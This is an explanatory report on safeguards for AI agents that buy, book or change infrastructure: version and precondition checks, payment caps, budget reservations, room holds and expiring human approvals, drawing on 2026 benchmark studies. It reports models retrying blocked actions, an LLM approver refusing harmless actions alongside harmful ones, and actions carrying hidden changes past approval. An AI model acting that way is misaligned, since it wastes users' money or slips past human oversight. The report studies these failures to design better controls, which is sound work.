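### How often each check gets in the way

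*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long et al., 2026) compares the checks on sixteen operations that agents perform on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone access. Its benchmark, ShiftGuard, pairs each harmful change with a harmless one. In one pair, an agent wants to put a data snapshot into use because it has passed validation. In the harmful case, the snapshot fails a new validation before the agent's request arrives, while in the harmless case only a field for auditors changes. Both changes raise the record's version from 17 to 18.

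The researchers ran the operations on a PostgreSQL database while a second program changed the data. If a method left a gap between checking and writing, the second program made its change during that gap. They tested each method with 1,600 harmful changes, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 attempts with no change.

| Method | Harmful changes that led to an unsafe write | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
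|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% |
| Reread, then write in a separate step | 100% | 0% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% |
| Precondition check | 0% | 0% |

The 80% follows from the design of the test, in which 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes altered the record itself. The version check blocked the action in all of those cases and in none of the other 320, where the change affected only a separate table. A hotel's rate of needless refusals would therefore depend on how often it edits its offers.

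Zheng and colleagues also tested changes that came at random times. With sixteen programs making changes and the agent pausing for 0.3 seconds, the version check needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were harmless. In the 70% setting, agents safely completed 78% of their attempts with the precondition check and 34% with the version check. Both checks took well under a millisecond, so speed was no reason to prefer either one.

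The researchers also collected 3,456 requests from three small language models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B) and replayed the same requests under each method. With the version check, 4.9% of the requests led to an unsafe write when the model supplied the version number, but none did when the harness used the number it had recorded while reading the data.

Nearly all the failures came from Phi-4-mini, which miscopied the version number in 43.7% of its requests. If it had seen version 17 but wrote 18, and a harmful change had just raised the version to 18, the check passed. A current frontier model would very likely copy the number correctly, but it doesn't need to, because the harness can attach the hotel's tag itself. The harness should also take the 400-euro limit directly from the user's instruction, so that a model that has just read a price of 430 euros can't raise the limit to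 match.

Even a better model would need a check. Without one, 41.7% of requests from the small Qwen and Gemma models led to unsafe writes. The figure was the same for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, because none of the models could detect that the data had changed. When asked how confident they were, the models gave answers that separated safe requests from unsafe ones about as well as guessing.

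The tasks were infrastructure work, not shopping, which probably makes the precondition check look more effective than it would be for purchases. A job's status is a single field with a few possible values, so a condition on it is easy to write. A hotel may state its cancellation terms in a paragraph of text, and ordinary code can detect that the wording has changed but not whether the guest is worse off.

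### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A precondition check covers only the conditions written into it. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their stated conditions did not cover, and the precondition check let all five through in every trial. In one, another job began to use a file after the agent had found it unused. In another, the approval for granting someone access had expired. The version check stopped three hazards because they changed the record it monitored, but it missed the other two because the changes were in another table.

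Version checks can catch changes that the five conditions above miss. Suppose the hotel removes breakfast from the offer, or adds a notice that building work starts next week. None of the conditions mentions breakfast or noise, so the booking goes through if only those conditions are checked. With a version check, the hotel refuses the booking and the harness can reread the offer. For a non-refundable booking, it is probably best to use the version check, then let ordinary code accept a new price within the limit and have the model judge whether the user would mind any other change.

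Neither check helps if the relevant fact is in a record it doesn't cover. Lyu and colleagues put the refund limit in a separate record and lowered it just after the agent's check. When the database compared only the order's version, the refund went through in all 100 repetitions, and when it also compared the limit's version, it rejected all 100. A hotel could have the same problem with a city tax stored apart from the room price, so the condition should apply to the final total the hotel calculates. The user's limit isn't in the hotel's database, so if the user lowers it to 350 euros after the harness has sent the request, the hotel will still enforce 400.

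The condition that no booking exists yet for this request has a similar weakness. If two copies of the request arrive together, the check may find no earlier booking for either, and both can go through. Zheng and colleagues found this kind of failure in tests that deleted a file only if no other record referred to it. The condition prevented the deletion if the reference already existed. But if another transaction was still adding the reference, the database checked the earlier state and deleted the file in all 100 trials. Making both transactions lock the same record first solved the problem and added about 0.2 milliseconds. For bookings, the hotel can instead set its database to reject a second booking with the same request identifier.

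*Global Coherence* (2026) notes that listing every fact behind a decision is particularly hard for a language model. An ordinary program has a definite set of reads, while a model's choice could depend on anything in its context, including a guest review or a remark the user made an hour ago. When Lyu and colleagues randomly removed 5% of the recorded links between facts and actions, 5.05% of the harmful changes got through. They suggest treating everything the model read as relevant when the links are uncertain, although this requires more rechecks. A developer who writes a booking tool can avoid most of this work because the same few conditions apply to almost every booking.

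### What a refusal should contain

After a refusal, a model may try the same action again. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small models and 1,839 blocked requests. The change had been harmful each time, so no retry could be safe.

| What the notice contained | Share of cases in which the model tried again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated reading of the data | 48.2% |
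| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A precondition has failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which precondition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

Nearly half of the drop in retries from 48.2% to 1.6% came from replacing the outdated reading with the current data. Most of the rest came from rewording the refusal as a failed precondition. Naming the exact condition reduced retries by a further 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest difference that would matter.

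The models also differed widely. When the notice gave only the version change and the current data, Llama-3.2-3B tried again in 86.7% of cases and Qwen3-4B in 1.2%. Stronger models, which the experiment didn't include, may therefore need less explanation. The check would have blocked the unsafe retries too, so they would have done no damage, but they waste time and money.

A 412 with no further detail is one of the least helpful notices in the table, so the harness should fetch the current offer and write the model a more specific message, such as "The booking was refused because the total is now 430 euros and the limit is 400."

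### When the shop accepts no conditions

An agent that books through an ordinary web page usually can't attach a condition to the booking. The best it can do is finish the slow steps first, such as filling in the guest's details and getting any approval, then reread the price and book immediately. The harness can do the final reread and the booking without returning to the model.

In ShiftGuard, rereading the data and then writing in a separate step gave no protection when the researchers forced a harmful change between the two steps. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with a reread led to unsafe writes in any setting, compared with 66% in one of the busiest settings with no check. The time between the steps was short because the program and the database ran close together. Over the internet it would be hundreds of times longer, but the test programs changed their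 records up to 320 times a second, far more often than a hotel changes its prices.

The agent can have the payment company enforce the price limit, so that it applies even during the remaining gap. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* specifies a token that stands in for the user's card and carries an allowance, which sets a maximum amount, a currency, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time. It currently supports only one-time allowances. For the hotel, the harness could request a token for at most 400 euros that works only for this checkout and expires in ten minutes. If the hotel then tried to charge 430 euros, the payment would fail, even if the agent was still using the old price of 380 euros.

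Adyen, a payment processor, documents the same fields. Stripe has a similar token in private preview. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent can revoke the token at any time and is notified when the seller uses it. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*, the token's record also includes the amount the seller has collected. So after a timeout, the agent can find out from Stripe, rather than the hotel, whether it has paid.

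These tokens work only with sellers that accept them. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* describes other tokens that Visa and Mastercard issue for agents, which Stripe says work anywhere that accepts their cards. A single-use card number with a spending limit serves the same purpose at an ordinary checkout.

The agent also has to decide how high to set the cap. Stripe says to match the transaction total, which would be 380 euros here. A price rise to 395 euros would then stop the payment, much as a version check would, even though the user would have accepted the new price. A cap of 400 euros would allow the increase, but Stripe lets the seller see a token's limits, so the hotel would learn how much the user is willing to pay.

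### What a cap cannot catch

A payment cap enforces only the first of the five booking conditions, and not always fully. If the guest pays a local tax at the reception desk, the stay can cost more than 400 euros without any charge exceeding the cap. The protocol's allowance has no fields for dates, room type or cancellation terms, so if the hotel makes the room non-refundable while the price stays at 380 euros, the payment still succeeds. The final reread can catch such a change if the harness compares the terms as well as the total.

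Many hotels take card details at booking but don't charge the guest until arrival. A payment token that expires in ten minutes would fail by then, while one that lasts until the stay leaves the hotel able to charge the card for weeks. If the hotel records the reservation before it charges the card, a declined payment can leave the user with an unpaid booking, so the agent shouldn't treat a declined payment as proof that no reservation exists.

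A cap on each payment does not prevent duplicates. If the agent requests a new one-time payment token with a 400-euro limit for each attempt, the hotel can charge 380 euros twice without exceeding either limit, and the user pays 760 euros. Reusing the first token for the retry should block the second charge, but the hotel may still record a second reservation.

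## How can the same money, room or budget be kept from being committed twice?

A user with 500 euros in an account can afford the 380-euro hotel room or a 300-euro flight, but not both. If two agents each check the balance before either pays, both checks pass, although the purchases cost 680 euros together. This is double-spending, in which two transactions use the same funds and each would be valid without the other. A hotel makes the same mistake when it promises its last room to two guests.

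To prevent double-spending, someone has to see every transaction and decide which came first. A bank does this for money in an account. It accepts the first payment and subtracts it from the balance in one step, then refuses the second because only 120 euros are left. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that introduced the digital currency, calls such an authority a mint and objects that the whole money system then depends on the company that runs it.

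### How Bitcoin settles the order

Bitcoin replaces the mint with a public record kept by many computers. They announce payments to each other and collect them into blocks. To add a block, a computer has to solve a puzzle by trial and error, which takes the network about ten minutes on average. Each block refers to the one before it, so the blocks form a chain. No valid chain can contain two payments that use the same coins. If two versions of the chain exist, the computers adopt the one that took more work to build, normally the longer one.

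A payment in the newest block is therefore not yet final, because a longer chain without it can still replace that block. *Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending* (Rosenfeld, 2012) describes how a dishonest buyer would exploit this. The buyer pays a merchant and secretly builds a second chain in which the same coins go back to the buyer. Once the merchant has delivered and the secret chain is longer than the public one, the buyer publishes it. Merchants protect themselves by waiting for several blocks, known as confirmations, before delivering.

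If an attacker has q = 10% of the computing power and the honest computers have p = 90%, the attacker finds an average of one block for every nine honest ones. The probability that an attacker z blocks behind ever catches up is (q/p)^z, which is 1/9 for one block and 1/81 for two.

Nakamoto assumes that the honest computers took exactly the average time to find the first block. In that time the attacker finds 1/9 of a block on average, and the probability of finding none is e^(−1/9), or 89.48%. The attacker is then one block behind and catches up one time in nine, which adds 9.94 percentage points to the chance of reversal. In the other 10.52% of cases, the attacker has already found a block and counts as having caught up. The total chance of reversal after one block is therefore 20.46%.

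For z blocks, the same reasoning gives

P = 1 − Σ (λ^k e^(−λ) / k!) × (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), summed from k = 0 to z, with λ = zq/p.

Here k is the number of blocks the attacker has found so far. For six blocks, λ is 2/3 and P is 0.024%, or about 1 in 4,100.

This is somewhat too optimistic. *Double Spend Races* (Grunspan and Pérez-Marco, 2017) points out that honest blocks sometimes take longer than average, which gives the attacker more time. For one block, the attacker has a 10% chance of finding the next block first and otherwise catches up one time in nine, so the corrected chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20%. After six blocks, it is 0.059%, or about 1 in 1,700, nearly two and a half times Nakamoto's figure.

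Waiting for six blocks is a common rule, but Rosenfeld finds nothing special about the number. An attacker with 30% of the computing power would still succeed 15.6% of the time after six blocks, and one with more than half would always succeed eventually. These odds apply only to someone who is trying to cheat, and most buyers are not. For an honest agent, the main effect is delay. A hotel that waits for six blocks confirms the room after about an hour, so the agent needs a room and a price that stay available that long.

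### Paying twice is a different problem

Double-spending means using the same money for two purchases, whereas an agent that pays twice spends two separate sums on one purchase. If the user has 1,000 euros and the agent pays the hotel 380 euros twice, both payments are valid, and there is no reason for a bank or blockchain to reject the second.

The x402 protocol illustrates the difference. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced it in May 2025 so that software could pay for web services automatically, mostly in the stablecoin USDC. By May 2026 it had carried about 130 million transactions, according to Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*. A payment usually works like this:

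1. The agent requests a paid service, and the server answers with HTTP status 402, "Payment Required", and its terms.
2. The agent signs an authorization that names the payer, the recipient, the amount, a period of validity and a random one-time number, called a nonce.
3. The agent repeats its request with the authorization attached. The server passes it to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and the balance and submits the payment to a blockchain.
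4. The program that manages the currency on the blockchain checks whether anyone has used the nonce before. If not, it transfers the money and marks the nonce as used.

Under version 2 of the x402 specification, a signed authorization can settle only once, however often the harness sends it. But if the agent signs a new authorization with a new nonce after a timeout, the blockchain has to treat it as a separate payment, because a payer may have good reasons to sign many payments at once. Eco's help page on this type of authorization gives the example of a payroll system that signs 100 paychecks in advance.

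The specification leaves the payer's budget management out of scope. x402's *Extensions Overview* lists an optional extension, a payment identifier, that can help a seller recognize a repeated payment. If a seller's developer declares an extension for a page but forgets to register it on the server, the software ignores the extension without warning.

An agent can't safely sign a second payment just because it was told the first one failed. Ling and colleagues explain that a facilitator can stop waiting before the blockchain confirms a payment and report a failure, even though the payment later goes through. If the agent then signs another payment, it pays twice.

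Resending the original authorization is safer than creating a new one. Ambient's *Restart-safe x402 subscriptions in TypeScript* tells developers to save the exact authorization before sending it and to keep automatic retry software away from the payment. Before starting over, an agent can cancel the old authorization on the blockchain or let it expire. In the specification's example, the authorization is valid for 65 seconds. After that it can't settle, so the harness only has to check whether it settled in time. An ordinary booking request has no such deadline, so a late commit is harder to rule out.

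The nonce protects the payer better than the seller. In each of 50 rounds, Ling and colleagues sent their own test shop 20 simultaneous requests with the same authorization. In 6% of the rounds, the shop delivered the service twice but received one payment. A shop can also lose money by delivering before the payment is final. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) found that this left up to 5.2% of deliveries unpaid in tests, even with an honest facilitator. Waiting for more confirmations lowers that risk but delays the service.

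### Setting money aside on a card

A reservation is a temporary claim on money, stock or budget that others can't use until the holder takes it up or it expires. The most familiar kind is a card authorization:

1. The hotel's payment system asks the user's bank to authorize 380 euros.
2. The bank checks the card and the funds. If it approves, it lowers the amount available to the user by 380 euros, although the money stays in the account.
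3. The hotel captures the payment, in full or in part, and the bank transfers the money.
4. If the hotel cancels the authorization or lets it expire, the bank makes the 380 euros available again. An authorization for an online purchase typically lasts about a week, and hotels can often get longer ones.

For the user with 500 euros, the flight purchase now fails at the second step because only 120 euros are available. An agent should therefore check the available amount, not the account balance.

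A duplicate authorization ties up the user's money even if the hotel never captures it. If the user has 1,000 euros and the agent's retry leads to a second 380-euro authorization, the two together tie up 760 euros, leaving the user 240 euros to spend until the hotel cancels one or it expires.

### Holding a room or a price

A hotel or airline can reserve a room or a seat in much the same way. In the hotel example, a 15-minute hold would work as follows:

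1. The agent asks for a hold. In one step, the hotel's database lowers the number of rooms left from 1 to 0 and records the hold with an identifier and an expiry time.
2. The agent finishes comparing hotels and gets any approval it needs.
3. The agent confirms the booking and includes the hold's identifier. The hotel checks that the hold is still valid and turns it into a booking, again in one step.
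4. If no confirmation arrives within 15 minutes, the hotel puts the room back on sale.

A hold also makes a timeout less harmful. If the hotel's reply to the first request is lost, the room is off sale for 15 minutes, but the user owes nothing. If the confirmation times out, the agent can send it again with the same identifier, since the hotel can turn each hold into a booking only once. The agent shouldn't ask for a new hold, because its own earlier hold may have taken the last room.

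Holding the room does not necessarily fix its price, and a seller can promise a price until a certain time without setting any stock aside. The payment terms in x402 include such a deadline, and Fireblocks shows an example with a quote valid for 300 seconds.

| Arrangement | What it secures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Card authorization for 380 euros | The money | Another guest takes the room, or the price rises |
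| Hold on the room | The room | The price rises, or the bank declines the card |
| Offer valid for 15 minutes | The price | Another guest takes the last room |

Ideally, the agent gets a hold on the room that includes the price and the cancellation terms. It should do this before the hotel authorizes the card, so that no money is tied up for a room that is no longer available.

The hotel has to check the hold's expiry time, because a confirmation that the agent sends five seconds before the deadline can arrive after it. If the hold has expired, the agent has to start again with a fresh price, because the hotel no longer has to honor the 380 euros the agent read earlier.

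### What abandoned holds cost the seller

While a hold lasts, the hotel can't sell the room to anyone else. The average number of rooms that abandoned holds keep off sale equals the number of holds abandoned per hour times the hours each one lasts. Suppose agents place 20 holds an hour at a 40-room hotel and let 16 of them lapse after 15 minutes. Those 16 holds keep an average of 16 × 0.25 = 4 rooms, a tenth of the hotel, off sale. If the agents released unwanted holds after three minutes, the average would fall to 0.8 rooms.

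A hold that lapses unused costs a half-empty hotel almost nothing, but on a busy night the hotel may have turned away a paying guest because of it. Agents could make this more common because they can hold rooms at five hotels in seconds while they compare them, which few people would bother to do.

Sellers can respond with shorter holds, deposits or a limit on how many holds each customer has. Ambient similarly limits each customer to 12 months of subscription in total, and unexpired pending orders count toward the limit. In its documentation, Ambient tells developers not to create renewal orders speculatively, because each one uses up capacity. A shopping agent should likewise hold only what it seriously expects to buy and cancel the hold when it chooses something else.

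### Two agents and one budget

A bank protects the money in an account, but it usually doesn't know that a household has set aside 400 euros for a trip. If the account holds 1,000 euros and two agents each see the trip budget as unspent, the bank accepts a 380-euro payment from each.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives a smaller example. A team has a daily limit of 10 credits and has spent 9. Two agents each want to transfer 1 credit, one from Alice's account and the other from Bob's. Each transfer correctly passes its check because 9 + 1 is within the limit, but together they bring the team's spending to 11. A version check on the two accounts would not help, because each transfer changes a different account and the conflict is in the team's total.

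The remedy is to treat the budget itself as something that agents can reserve. The budget software approves a request only if

money spent + money reserved + new request ≤ limit,

and it records the new reservation in the same step. When the first agent reserves 380 of the 400 euros, only 20 remain, so the second agent's request fails before it contacts a hotel. If the first booking succeeds, the software moves the 380 euros from reserved to spent. If the hotel refuses, the software returns them to the budget.

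Even a spending limit enforced by the blockchain can let a buyer commit the same money more than once if nothing reserves it. Some x402 sellers charge for AI output after producing it, because they don't know the cost in advance. They check only that the buyer's remaining allowance exceeds a small minimum. Ling and colleagues gave a test buyer an allowance of one US cent and sent 50 requests at once. All 50 passed the check, because unsettled payments don't reduce the allowance. Only 4 of the 50 payments settled. The limit protected the buyer's money, but the seller had done almost five cents' worth of work and bore the loss.

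### What coordination changed in tests

Peng and Wu built MasuGate, a system that sits between agents and the services they use. An administrator writes the rules, such as a daily spending limit for each team. Each service's developers declare which budgets or stocks an action reads and changes. MasuGate runs actions that involve the same budget one at a time, and it checks the rule and records the spending as one protected operation. Actions that involve different budgets can run at the same time.

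In the main test, 256 transfers drew on one budget that had room for 50.

| Method | Transfers made, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| Check, then pay, without coordination | 79.4 |
| The same, with the rule checked by the policy language Cedar | 80.8 |
| One lock for all transfers | 50 |
| A database transaction written for this rule | 50 |
| MasuGate, with or without reservations | 50 |

Without coordination, the team overspent by about 60%. It didn't make all 256 transfers because the later checks included some of the earlier spending. Cedar didn't help because it evaluated a spending total that the caller had read beforehand. An ordinary lock or a well-written transaction achieved exactly 50, as MasuGate did.

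The methods differed more in speed. In a separate test with 16 budgets, where each transfer took 10 milliseconds of work, a single lock for everything allowed 52.7 transfers a second and MasuGate without reservations allowed 86.4. When the work took almost no time, the single lock was slightly faster because MasuGate's bookkeeping took up a larger share of the total time.

Peng and Wu also simulated purchases that drew on team budgets, stock and a daily cost limit for each agent. One system they tested, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, checks and charges the daily cost limit in a single step, and no run exceeded that limit. In this setup, however, the toolkit only checked team budgets and stock, and the database recorded the purchases later. In every run, one team overspent and one item was oversold. On average, 59.0 of the toolkit's 71.6 completed purchases were valid, compared with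 all 70.6 under MasuGate.

These workloads were all scripted and used no language model. In the purchasing test, a 50-millisecond pause stood in for an agent's reasoning. The results show what happens when requests collide, but not how often real agents' requests do. A household won't send 256 payments at once, but a user who gives two agents the same instruction may well cause two requests to collide.

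### Keeping the budget while a person decides

When a purchase waits for approval, others have more time to spend the same money. The budget software can check the limit again after approval, or reserve the money while the approver decides.

Peng and Wu compared these methods by simulating 64 clients whose transfers were spread over up to 64 teams. A tenth of the transfers waited one second for approval, and other transfers competed for the same budgets. The table gives the share of approvals that became unusable because someone else had spent the money, and the share of unrelated transfers that finished during the wait.

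| Method | Approvals lost | Unrelated transfers finished, 8 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything until the decision | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Check again after approval (MasuGate) | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| Lock the affected team's budget | 0% | 100% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| Reserve the amount | 0% | 100% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

Checking again prevented overspending, but the system then refused every purchase that a person had approved. The refusal rate was 100% because the test always included a competitor that took the money first. If nobody else touches a budget for an hour, checking again would lead to few refusals or none.

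Reservations preserved every approval. They did not delay unrelated work with up to eight teams, but they did under heavier load. At 16 teams, 56.2% of unrelated transfers finished in time instead of 75.0%, which Peng and Wu attribute to queues in the prototype and its database. Reserving the amount was still faster than locking the team's whole budget, because the software could refuse a competing transfer immediately instead of making it wait for the person's decision.

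For a hotel booking, such a delay hardly matters, while a lost approval means the user must decide again. Reserving the money is therefore better if several agents share the budget. If the agent may accept a price of up to 400 euros, the software should reserve the full 400 and release the remaining 20 once the hotel has charged 380.

### Where a shared budget stops working

Budget software can count only the spending that passes through it. MasuGate's guarantee no longer holds if an administrator or another tool changes the same budget directly. In a household, one agent might pay through OpenAI's wallet and another through Meta's Muse, and neither company's software would necessarily have a record of the other's reservations. A shared card with a 400-euro limit for the whole trip would cap the two agents' combined spending, because every payment has to go through the same bank. It would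 stop a duplicate booking only if too little of the limit was left to pay for it.

Timeouts are also difficult, because the hotel's database and the budget software can't commit in a single step. Suppose the first agent reserves 380 euros, sends the booking request and gets no reply. If the budget software treats the timeout as a failure and releases the money, the second agent can spend it even though the first booking may have succeeded. The software should keep the 380 euros reserved until someone has confirmed whether the hotel made the booking. Peng and Wu suggest a similar procedure for outside services but leave its design and testing to future work.

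## When should the agent ask a person, and how long does the approval stay valid?

Reserving the money for a purchase, as MasuGate does, keeps it available while a person decides whether to approve the purchase. But the price, the cancellation terms or the user's plans can change before the person answers. If the agent asks too often, the user may also stop reading the questions. Developers therefore have to decide which purchases need approval, what each approval covers and when it expires.

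### What agents ask today

ChatGPT Wallet and Meta's Muse both ask the user to approve every purchase. Google's agentic checkout feature buys from a store's website at the user's direction, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The protocol, AP2, is an open standard for payments by agents that Google created and has since donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group. AP2 lets a user who is present see and approve the final checkout. A user who will be away can instead approve a set of limits in advance, and the agent later buys within them without asking again. Glenbrook's *Google* quotes the company's announcement that the current version, 0.2, introduced purchases made while the user is away.

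The harness can block every payment until the user approves it, so the user's safety doesn't depend on the model recognizing a risky purchase. Asking every time also makes sense while nobody knows very well how often these agents buy the wrong thing. But an agent that makes thousands of small payments a day can't ask about each one.

### Weighing a question against its cost

A simple rule is that the agent should ask when the loss it can expect to prevent is greater than the cost of asking:

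p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the purchase would be wrong, because the agent misunderstood the user or something relevant has changed. d is the chance that the user would notice the mistake, and L is the loss if nobody does. C is the loss from interrupting the user, including any loss from what may happen to the offer while the agent waits.

In the hotel example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent misunderstood the request and a 1% chance that the offer has changed in a way only a person can judge, so p is about 2%. Suppose also that the user would notice four out of five of these problems when asked, and that a wrong non-refundable booking costs 380 euros. Asking then prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × 380 = 6.08 euros.

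To estimate the cost of asking, suppose the user's attention is worth 50 cents and the answer takes 20 minutes. If the price changes once an hour on average, it has a 28% chance of changing in that time. If a quarter of those changes put the room over the limit, and the next-best hotel costs 30 euros more, waiting costs an average of 0.28 × 0.25 × 30 = 2.10 euros. The total cost of asking is about 2.60 euros, so the agent should ask.

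| Situation | Expected loss that asking prevents | Cost of asking | Should the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable room | 6.08 euros | 2.60 euros | Yes |
| The same, with the room and price on hold until the user answers | 6.08 euros | 0.50 euros | Yes |
| Free cancellation, so a mistake costs about 20 euros in time and trouble | 0.32 euros | 2.60 euros | No |
| Non-refundable room, but the user barely reads the request (d = 0.2) | 1.52 euros | 2.60 euros | No |

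These inputs are invented, and p is the hardest to estimate in practice. Asking about the non-refundable room is worthwhile if p is above 0.9% without a hold, or above about 0.2% with one. For an irrevocable bank transfer of 5,000 euros, a question that costs 50 cents is worth asking even if only one transfer in 8,000 would be wrong.

The estimate of p leaves out the risk that the price is out of date, because asking the user does little to reduce that risk. If the agent asks "Book this room for 380 euros?" when the room already costs 430, the user can't tell and will probably approve. So the harness should reread the price first and ask the user only about what code can't decide.

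### Approvals that nobody reads

The rule treats d as fixed, but d probably falls as the agent asks more questions. Many people accept cookie notices and software licenses without reading them. An agent that asks before opening each page and applying each search filter teaches its user to approve the payment request without reading it, too. The question about the non-refundable room may then no longer be worth asking, as the last row of the table shows. It can even do harm, because the company then has a record of consent from someone who didn't read the request.

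A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading. If 98% of an agent's proposed bookings are right, a careful reader will also approve about 98% of them. Developers can measure d more directly by giving test users some requests with a deliberate error, such as the wrong dates, and counting how many they catch.

Even a careful approver can judge only what the request contains. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Approved Actions*, using a language model as the approver. They built 38 pairs of actions. In each pair, one action did only what it was supposed to do, while the other also made a hidden change to the system. The approver saw the same description for both. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, allowed the action in 8 pairs and withheld approval in 30, mostly by asking to refer the decision to someone else. It therefore stopped 30 harmful actions, but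 also 30 harmless ones. Software that examined the actual changes distinguished the two actions in all 38 pairs.

A person who saw the same descriptions could not have told the pairs apart any better. An approval request for a hotel booking should therefore show the final total, the dates and the cancellation terms, and highlight whatever differs from the user's instruction. A request that contains only "Allow the agent to continue?" encourages people to approve without checking or to refuse every time.

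Asking every time therefore makes the most sense at the final step of an irreversible purchase. Most people make so few of these purchases that approval fatigue shouldn't be a serious problem. The agent can search, compare and place short holds without asking. For small routine payments, the user can approve a budget once.

### What an approval should cover

A stale approval is a person's consent to a transaction whose relevant facts have since changed. It can be hard to spot because the approval may be genuine, recent and, for a hotel booking, for the right hotel. To detect it, the harness needs a record of which facts the user agreed to and how much each is allowed to change.

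| What the approval fixes | In the hotel example | Changes it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One room of the chosen type for the two chosen nights | None |
| Seller | This hotel, and the company that collects its payments | None |
| Total | At most 400 euros, including taxes and fees | Any total up to 400 euros |
| Terms | Free cancellation, or the stated non-refundable rate | Only a change that is clearly better for the guest |
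| Number of executions | One booking | None |
| Expiry | A stated time | None |

The approval screen should show both the current price and the maximum, for instance "380 euros now, up to 400 if the price changes". If it shows only 380 euros, the user may reasonably believe that the agent will pay no more than that.

Terms are harder to handle, and the agent should ask the user again about an unclear change to a non-refundable purchase. The limit of one booking must also still apply after a failed connection. Otherwise the agent could treat a timeout as permission to use the same approval for a second booking.

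### When the price moves while the user decides

Suppose the agent asks for approval at noon, when the room costs 380 euros. The hotel raises the price to 395 euros at 12:08 and to 420 euros at 12:15.

Suppose the user approves at 12:10, and the harness then rereads the offer and finds a total of 395 euros. This is within the approved ceiling, so the harness can book and tell the user about the higher price. If the approval screen showed only 380 euros, the harness should ask again, even though the original instruction allowed 400.

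If the user approves at 12:20, the approval is stale because the room now costs 420 euros, which is 40 euros more than the price shown and 20 euros over the limit. Approving the old price does not raise the limit. The agent should report both differences and let the user choose between paying more and looking elsewhere. A new approval needs its own ceiling, and the old approval should end so that the agent can't use both.

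The harness also has to measure increases from the original price. Suppose a developer lets the agent accept increases of up to 7% without asking, but the harness compares each price with the previous one. The step from 380 to 395 is 3.9% and the step from 395 to 420 is 6.3%, so both pass, although the total increase is 10.5%. A fixed price ceiling would also prevent this.

The price could also fall to 390 euros at 12:25. If the agent has not yet told the user about the increase, it can still use the approval, as long as the approval has not expired and the other facts are the same. If the agent has already told the user that the room is too expensive, it should ask again, because the user may have started to make other plans.

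Showing the user a live price helps, but the hotel can still change it just as the user taps. The agent needs a conditional booking or a payment cap of 400 euros to guard against that change.

### Tying an approval to one execution

Zhang and colleagues built EffectMatch, a system that ties each approval to a particular situation and lets the agent use it only once. In their main example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". If the company then blocks the vendor, the payment request still looks the same, but the reason for approving it no longer holds.

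EffectMatch handles this in three stages:

1. The application states which lasting changes it approves. The system ties this approval to its source, the current state of the task, the version of the agent's plan, an expiry time and one execution.
2. Just before acting, it checks that the state and plan are unchanged, then marks the approval as used in one indivisible step. A second worker or a retry finds that the approval has already been spent.
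3. Where the service allows it, the system carries out the action provisionally, compares the actual changes with the approved ones, and commits only if they match.

The researchers then removed individual parts of the system to see whether they mattered. The complete system blocked all 20 attempts to reuse an approval, but without the single-use rule, all 20 produced a duplicate effect. Another test used 45 cases in which the action's result was correct but the approval belonged to a different execution. EffectMatch rejected all 45, while the version without the relevant checks accepted them all.

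The system did not block correct work in most of the tests. On 12 shopping, support and travel tasks, it accepted all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 whose results differed from the approval. With real language models, 51 of 54 runs initially saved the right result, and the other three did so after the researchers fixed how the software completed a run. However, the tests used simulated business services and faults that the researchers introduced deliberately.

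EffectMatch's check of the task's state could be too strict for a hotel booking. If that state includes the price, a rise from 380 to 395 euros invalidates the approval, just as a version check would block the booking. A developer could instead record the 400-euro ceiling as the approved condition and check the current total against it.

An outside agent also usually can't make a provisional booking in the hotel's database. When it can't, EffectMatch can limit the request to what the user approved and check the result afterward, but it can't undo the booking. A hotel that offers draft reservations would allow a check before the booking becomes final.

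The single-use rule also has a drawback. If the harness crashes after marking an approval as used but before sending the request, the user has to approve again. This is inconvenient, but better than a second non-refundable booking. EffectMatch also requires new authority for a later retry, so the agent may have to ask the user again after a timeout.

### Why one time limit does not fit every purchase

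The simplest protection against stale approvals is a deadline, such as 15 minutes. But how much can change in 15 minutes depends on the purchase. If a hotel changes its price once a day on average, the chance of a change in that time is about 1%, compared with 22% if it changes the price once an hour.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, found similarly large differences in self-adaptive systems, programs that monitor conditions and adjust their own settings. They used five simulators, including ones for a sensor network, an online marketplace that repairs its own faults and a system that assigns jobs to computers. In the sensor network, a proposed adjustment was acceptable if at most 10% of data packets were being lost.

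The researchers kept each proposed action fixed and applied the same rule to it again later. After eight simulator steps, the verdict had changed for 5.3% of actions in the job system and 48.4% in the sensor network. These figures include rejected actions that had since become acceptable. Of the actions that were acceptable at first, 3.4% to 24.7% had become unacceptable.

Eight steps cover different amounts of time in each simulator, which could explain part of the difference. How the share of changed verdicts grows within each simulator is more informative. In the sensor network, nearly 48% of verdicts had already changed after one step, and waiting longer made little difference. In the marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. Shortening a deadline from eight steps to one would therefore have helped much more in the marketplace than in the sensor network.

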